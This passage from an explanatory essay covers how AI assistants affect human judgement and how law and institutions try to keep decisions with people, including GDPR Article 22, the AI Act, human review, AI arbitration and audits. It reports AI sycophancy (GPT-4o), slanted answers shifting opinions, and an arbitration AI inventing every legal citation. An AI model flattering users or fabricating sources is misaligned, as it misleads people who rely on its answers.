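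Suppose an assistant is right 99 times in 100 and a two-minute check catches half of its mistakes. On average, a user would spend nearly seven hours checking 200 answers to catch one mistake. That may be worth it if the mistake could lead to an unnecessary operation, but not if it could only ruin a meal. An assistant could therefore save its questions for decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. This might help people like those in the British trial, who followed high-stakes advice almost as readily as any other.

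Even well-placed friction can put people off. In BIT's trial, 35% of people with the questioning assistant didn't finish, compared with 6% of those without AI. The questions may account for little of this, since 30% of people who had to use the assistant that gave answers didn't finish either. Both groups of assistant users typically spent just under ten minutes on the study, and most of the extra time probably came from having to write a message and wait for a reply.

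Companies that train on users' ratings may remove friction without meaning to. As reported earlier, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. A written commitment may not prevent this. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when training on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. One remedy would be to ask users a month later whether they are glad they took the advice. They would know more by then, although people also tend to defend choices they have made.

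A competitor can also offer an assistant that answers immediately and never asks what the user thinks. If users prefer it, the more careful company loses customers and has a reason to copy its rival. Research may be moving in the same direction. Xu and colleagues used software to classify 1,223 papers on how people use AI, and found that the share defending human judgement fell from 19.1% in 2025 to 13.1% in early 2026. About two-thirds of the 2026 papers favoured making AI as effortless as possible. The software may have misclassified some papers, and research topics aren't a direct guide to what companies sell.

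Some of these techniques should survive competition because they make the answers better. A patient has no reason to prefer an assistant that leaves out the warning about a locked knee. Businesses that could lose money on a wrong answer will also want to know when an assistant is unsure. Assistants that ask questions are harder to sell, but there is some demand for them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced learning modes that guide students towards an answer. However, students can leave these modes whenever they like, and probably will when a deadline is close.

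### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

An assistant that has the answer but makes a user work for it treats her as a pupil, whether or not she wants to learn. If she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, replying with a question could be dangerous as well as annoying. In less urgent cases, she may still reach a worse answer than the one the assistant withheld, as the two-judge example showed. Developers who decide that she should think harder are also using their influence over her, even if they do it for the sake of her independence.

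This is a strong objection to assistants that only ask questions, but it doesn't apply to most of the other techniques. Telling the knee patient how sure the assistant is, or giving her the strongest argument for surgery, gives her more information. Asking for her view first delays the answer by a few seconds, and she could skip the question.

Consent also matters. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an assistant could, if the user wishes, ask what she thinks of her essay's structure before offering to write the essay. A person could also ask her assistant to question her before she makes any large purchase. But people who have stopped judging for themselves may be the least likely to choose such a setting. Turning it on by default and making it easy to turn off seems a reasonable compromise, though it protects only those who leave it on.

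The objection is also weaker when the assistant has no correct answer to withhold. The woman deciding about her father's care home should get a direct answer about dementia, but the assistant can't look up how much of her life she is willing to give up for him. It could ask her that first, and still give its opinion if she wants it.

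## Can law and institutions reserve the final decision for people?

A law can require the knee patient's clinic and insurer to keep a person in charge of her treatment, whatever the assistant's developer wants and however busy the staff are. But both already have someone formally in charge, since a doctor signs the booking and a reviewer answers the appeal. To help the patient, a law has to work even when those people have stopped using the powers they still hold.

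### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

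A company could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying an employee to approve every result unread. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that this kind of token approval doesn't count as human involvement, but they can seldom see whether the employee reviews the results.

In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and got only a general answer. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing because the bank was free to lend.

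The Court had two main reasons, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that the bank almost always refused the loan when a score was too low, and any other reading would leave people unprotected. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that under such a reading, the applicant couldn't have demanded the reasoning from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or obtained it from the bank, which generally wouldn't have it. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. The Court left a German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review.

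This reasoning covers authority that exists only in practice, because it depends on what happens to people after a low score rather than on who has the formal power to refuse them. Suppose the clinic's rules require a surgeon to decide, but the clinic books an operation whenever the assistant recommends one. A court following SCHUFA could treat the recommendation as the decision despite the clinic's rules.

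The Court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly." A high rate of agreement doesn't prove deference, because two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions. A better test is to compare the reviewer's decisions with those she would make alone. In the earlier two-judge example, the person disagreed with the AI on 34 questions out of 100. If a reviewer of similar ability disagreed on only two, the AI would be making many of her decisions.

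Article 22 covers what organisations do to people, so it doesn't apply when the patient herself treats an assistant's answer as final. Its rules on health data are stricter, but they allow automated decisions with explicit consent, which a patient in pain will probably give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

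### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

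These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and says the delay is meant to give regulators time to prepare standards and guidance.

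Being aware of automation bias may not help much. In the writing experiments described earlier, warning people that an assistant was slanted didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task and don't profile people. A company can call a recommendation preparatory even if its staff always follow it, which resembles the argument SCHUFA lost. And a general assistant isn't high-risk merely because a patient at home asks it about her knee.

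The Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers general assistants too. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot designed to frighten people into handing over their savings would probably meet all these conditions. An assistant that made millions of people slightly more favourable to one tax policy probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to show significant harm to any of them. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These bans, which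 took effect on 2 December 2026, have little to do with influence over belief.

### Does the human in the loop decide anything?

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a "human in the loop," a person who must approve or can overrule what the system recommends. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting wrong recommendations. He also argues that the policies make things worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the official who signs off on its recommendations, then blame that official when the system fails. He writes that the policies "provide cover for fundamental concerns" about using algorithms in government at all.

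Official records give his first point some support. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which affected what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributed this to clerks' lack of time, their fear of justifying a change to supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

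Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can overrule its rating, but Spanish officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that officers accept it about 95% of the time. That could mean the ratings are good, that officers don't question them, or some of both.

A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre separates these explanations better, because the researchers controlled what the AI recommended. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice, and they were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that didn't.

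The reviewer who handles the knee patient's appeal may have hardly any time to look at it. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Since January 2025 California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary when an insurer reviews it, but a professional can comply with a law like this on paper while spending very little time on each case.

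People in some other jobs often override computers. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts, many of which were unimportant. Overriding does not always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled an algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Anyone who thinks people should defer to a better decision-maker can fairly ask why the 90% should keep the final decision. Override rates should therefore be reported with evidence about which cases people override.

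### Building oversight that can be tested

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these people had jobs that made oversight impossible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. An insurer's reviewer who gets 40 appeals an hour and sees only the assistant's summary lacks at least the relevant information. If her bonus depends on speed, she may also lack the right intentions.

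There is some evidence that overseers with better information catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score alongside the report. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

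For decades, airports have tested screeners' attention by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording how many the screeners find. An insurer could test its reviewers the same way, by giving them 50 appeals in which it knows the assistant's recommendation is wrong. If they caught ten, their true detection rate would probably be between 11% and 33%, and the insurer could hardly claim they were a reliable safeguard.

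An institution could have other reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the assistant's recommendation. If these reviewers disagreed with the assistant on 15% of cases and the regular reviewers disagreed on 1%, the recommendation would be changing what reviewers decide. Researchers would then need to find out who was right in the cases where the two groups differed.

Both tests cost money, and neither finds a mistake that the assistant and all the reviewers share. But they answer much of Green's objection. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to win public approval. So he and his critics agree that someone should test the oversight. The AI Act comes close to this by requiring effective oversight, but it doesn't explicitly require organisations to measure how many wrong recommendations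 their staff catch.

### A minister with a title and little known power

Albania's government launched the AI system Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot for public services and made it a cabinet minister that September. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids for government contracts. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had said Diella's decisions would be auditable but hadn't fully explained how it would oversee contracts. The post still exists. In November the government used a video message from Diella's avatar to present a plan for centralising procurement, as 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports.

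The agency that built Diella is at the centre of a corruption case. In December 2025 Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging contracts for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation was still open in August, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's own development isn't among the contracts in question. But if Diella ever does judge bids, whoever controls the agency could change how it judges them, so the fact that Diella can't take bribes would offer little protection if the people who maintain it can be bribed.

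Diella has a formal office, but there is no publicly known case in which its verdict settled a contract. The knee patient's assistant seems close to the opposite, since it settles her treatment without having any office.

### AI in arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let an arbitrator settle it privately instead of going to court. Courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds, so an arbitrator's decision is unusually final. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, one of the largest arbitration organisations, launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. The association limits it to disputes between two parties that can be settled from documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

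The AI first summarises each side's case, and the parties can correct the summary. It then drafts a reasoned award based on past decisions and a standard set of rules. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs the final version. The Association claims this saves at least 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost. Both parties must agree to use the system, which partly answers Estlund's question about what gives a better judge the authority to decide.

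Few parties seem to have wanted the AI arbitrator at first. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, although the Association expected to extend it to other kinds of case later that year. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. Publishing how often they do each would be a useful start, and the Association could add blind reviews of the kind described above.

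People's doubts may also fade as they use such tools. In the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who used AI regularly trusted it more than those who didn't. Regular users may have learned that it deserves their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it.

The Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026) allows arbitrators to use AI for help but not to let it drive the decision. An association of care homes and a care provider had lost a dispute with a public health agency and asked the court to annul the award. The arbitrator had used AI without telling anyone it would help decide the case, and the AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The court annulled the award on 22 April 2026, the first publicly reported case of its kind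 according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The Canadian law firm BLG (2026) thinks the same standard for using AI extends to judges.

The invented citations made this an easy case. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such obvious mistakes. Better AI tools would make awards more likely to be right. But as the tools stop inventing cases, an arbitrator who signs a draft unread will leave fewer traces, and the losing party will have less evidence to show a court that a person didn't decide the award.

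### Rules for judges

California has tried to reserve some legal decisions for people by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to it and remain responsible for the award, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy software company. Judges must disclose when they, or anyone who helped research or draft an order, relied on generative AI.

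The American Arbitration Association opposed an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Much will depend on what counts as part of a decision. Asking an AI to arrange documents by date surely delegates nothing important, but an arbitrator who lets it choose which facts belong in the summary may be letting it decide most of the case.

Disclosing the use of AI gives the losing side a reason to examine an order more closely, but it works only if judges know when their staff have used it. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors and later explained that people in their offices had used AI to draft them. One of the judges, Julien Neals, said that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers.

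Appeals protect better than either rule because another judge reviews the case and can reverse the result. Opposing lawyers also have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Both safeguards would be weaker if the appeal judges and both sides' lawyers consulted the same AI assistant.

### Competition and portable memory

These rules apply to organisations that make decisions about people. They do little about a few companies advising most of the population. Reformers have proposed other remedies for that problem.

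Competition authorities want more providers. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Rules like this help rivals reach users, who can then leave a company that starts slanting its answers, but such rules don't make the rivals' answers independent of one another. In the earlier calculation, even ten equally popular assistants would often give two people the same wrong answer. Competition may also reward the assistant that flatters people most.

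Switching assistants is harder for someone whose current one has stored information about her for years. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit backed by Apple, Google and Meta, promotes tools for moving personal data between services, including AI services. Article 20 of the GDPR already lets people take the data they have provided to one company and move it to another, but according to European regulators this doesn't include what the company has inferred from that data. Some companies voluntarily go further. Anthropic, for example, lets users paste in a summary of what another assistant has stored about them.

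Portable memory would let the knee patient change assistants without explaining her job and medical history again. It could also transfer an old mistake. If her first assistant had talked her into surgery and then recorded it as her preference, the second would start from that preference and might seem to confirm the advice independently. She would get a better second opinion by transferring the facts about her knee without the first assistant's conclusions.

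### Public models and outside audits

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for publicly funded AI as an alternative to corporate models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released such a model, Apertus, whose training data and methods are open to inspection. A public developer doesn't need to keep people chatting or please advertisers, and outside researchers can trace a slant in the model's answers back to its training text.

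Apertus shows that a public institution can build such a model, but it is well behind the best commercial systems, so it may not attract many users. A government that pays for a model may want to influence its answers. A public model trained on much the same text as the others may also make the same mistakes.

Outside auditors could examine the assistants people use. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, including how they handle risks to public debate. In a similar effort with language models, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. People in both parties perceived most of the models as leaning left, and instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

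Audits can detect slants too small for any one user to notice. Suppose an even-handed assistant favours each side of a dispute in half of its answers, and a slanted one favours one side in 52%. A person who asks ten questions could not reliably tell them apart. An auditor who collected about 4,900 independent answers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she repeated the test every week, she could also catch a change like those made to Grok's instructions soon after it was made.

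She would still need a standard for what counts as favouring a side. The Americans in Westwood's study rated how slanted answers seemed to them, and a true answer can seem slanted because it is unwelcome. An audit that uses fresh accounts would also miss what an assistant tells someone who has used it for two years. Companies would have to give auditors realistic test accounts with long histories, or let volunteers share their own conversations.

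### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers have a legal duty to put their patients' and clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries" with similar duties, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have since developed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. A duty of this kind for AI assistants would stop a developer from having its assistant recommend the clinic that paid the developer most. It could also give users a claim against a company that deliberately trained its assistant to make them dependent.

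Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They also feared that the idea would make dominant companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from breaking them up. This fear resembles Green's complaint about human oversight. No country seems to have imposed a general duty of this kind on AI assistants. In the United States, the Data Care Act, a bill first introduced in 2018, would have required online services to act loyally with people's data, but Congress hasn't passed it.

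A duty of loyalty would also need a rule for cases where a user's wishes and interests differ. If the knee patient wants to hear that surgery is the right choice but the evidence points the other way, a loyal doctor tells her what the evidence shows, but a company could claim that it was serving her by agreeing. Even a completely loyal assistant could be wrong about her knee, and she might check its advice less because she had good reason to trust its motives.
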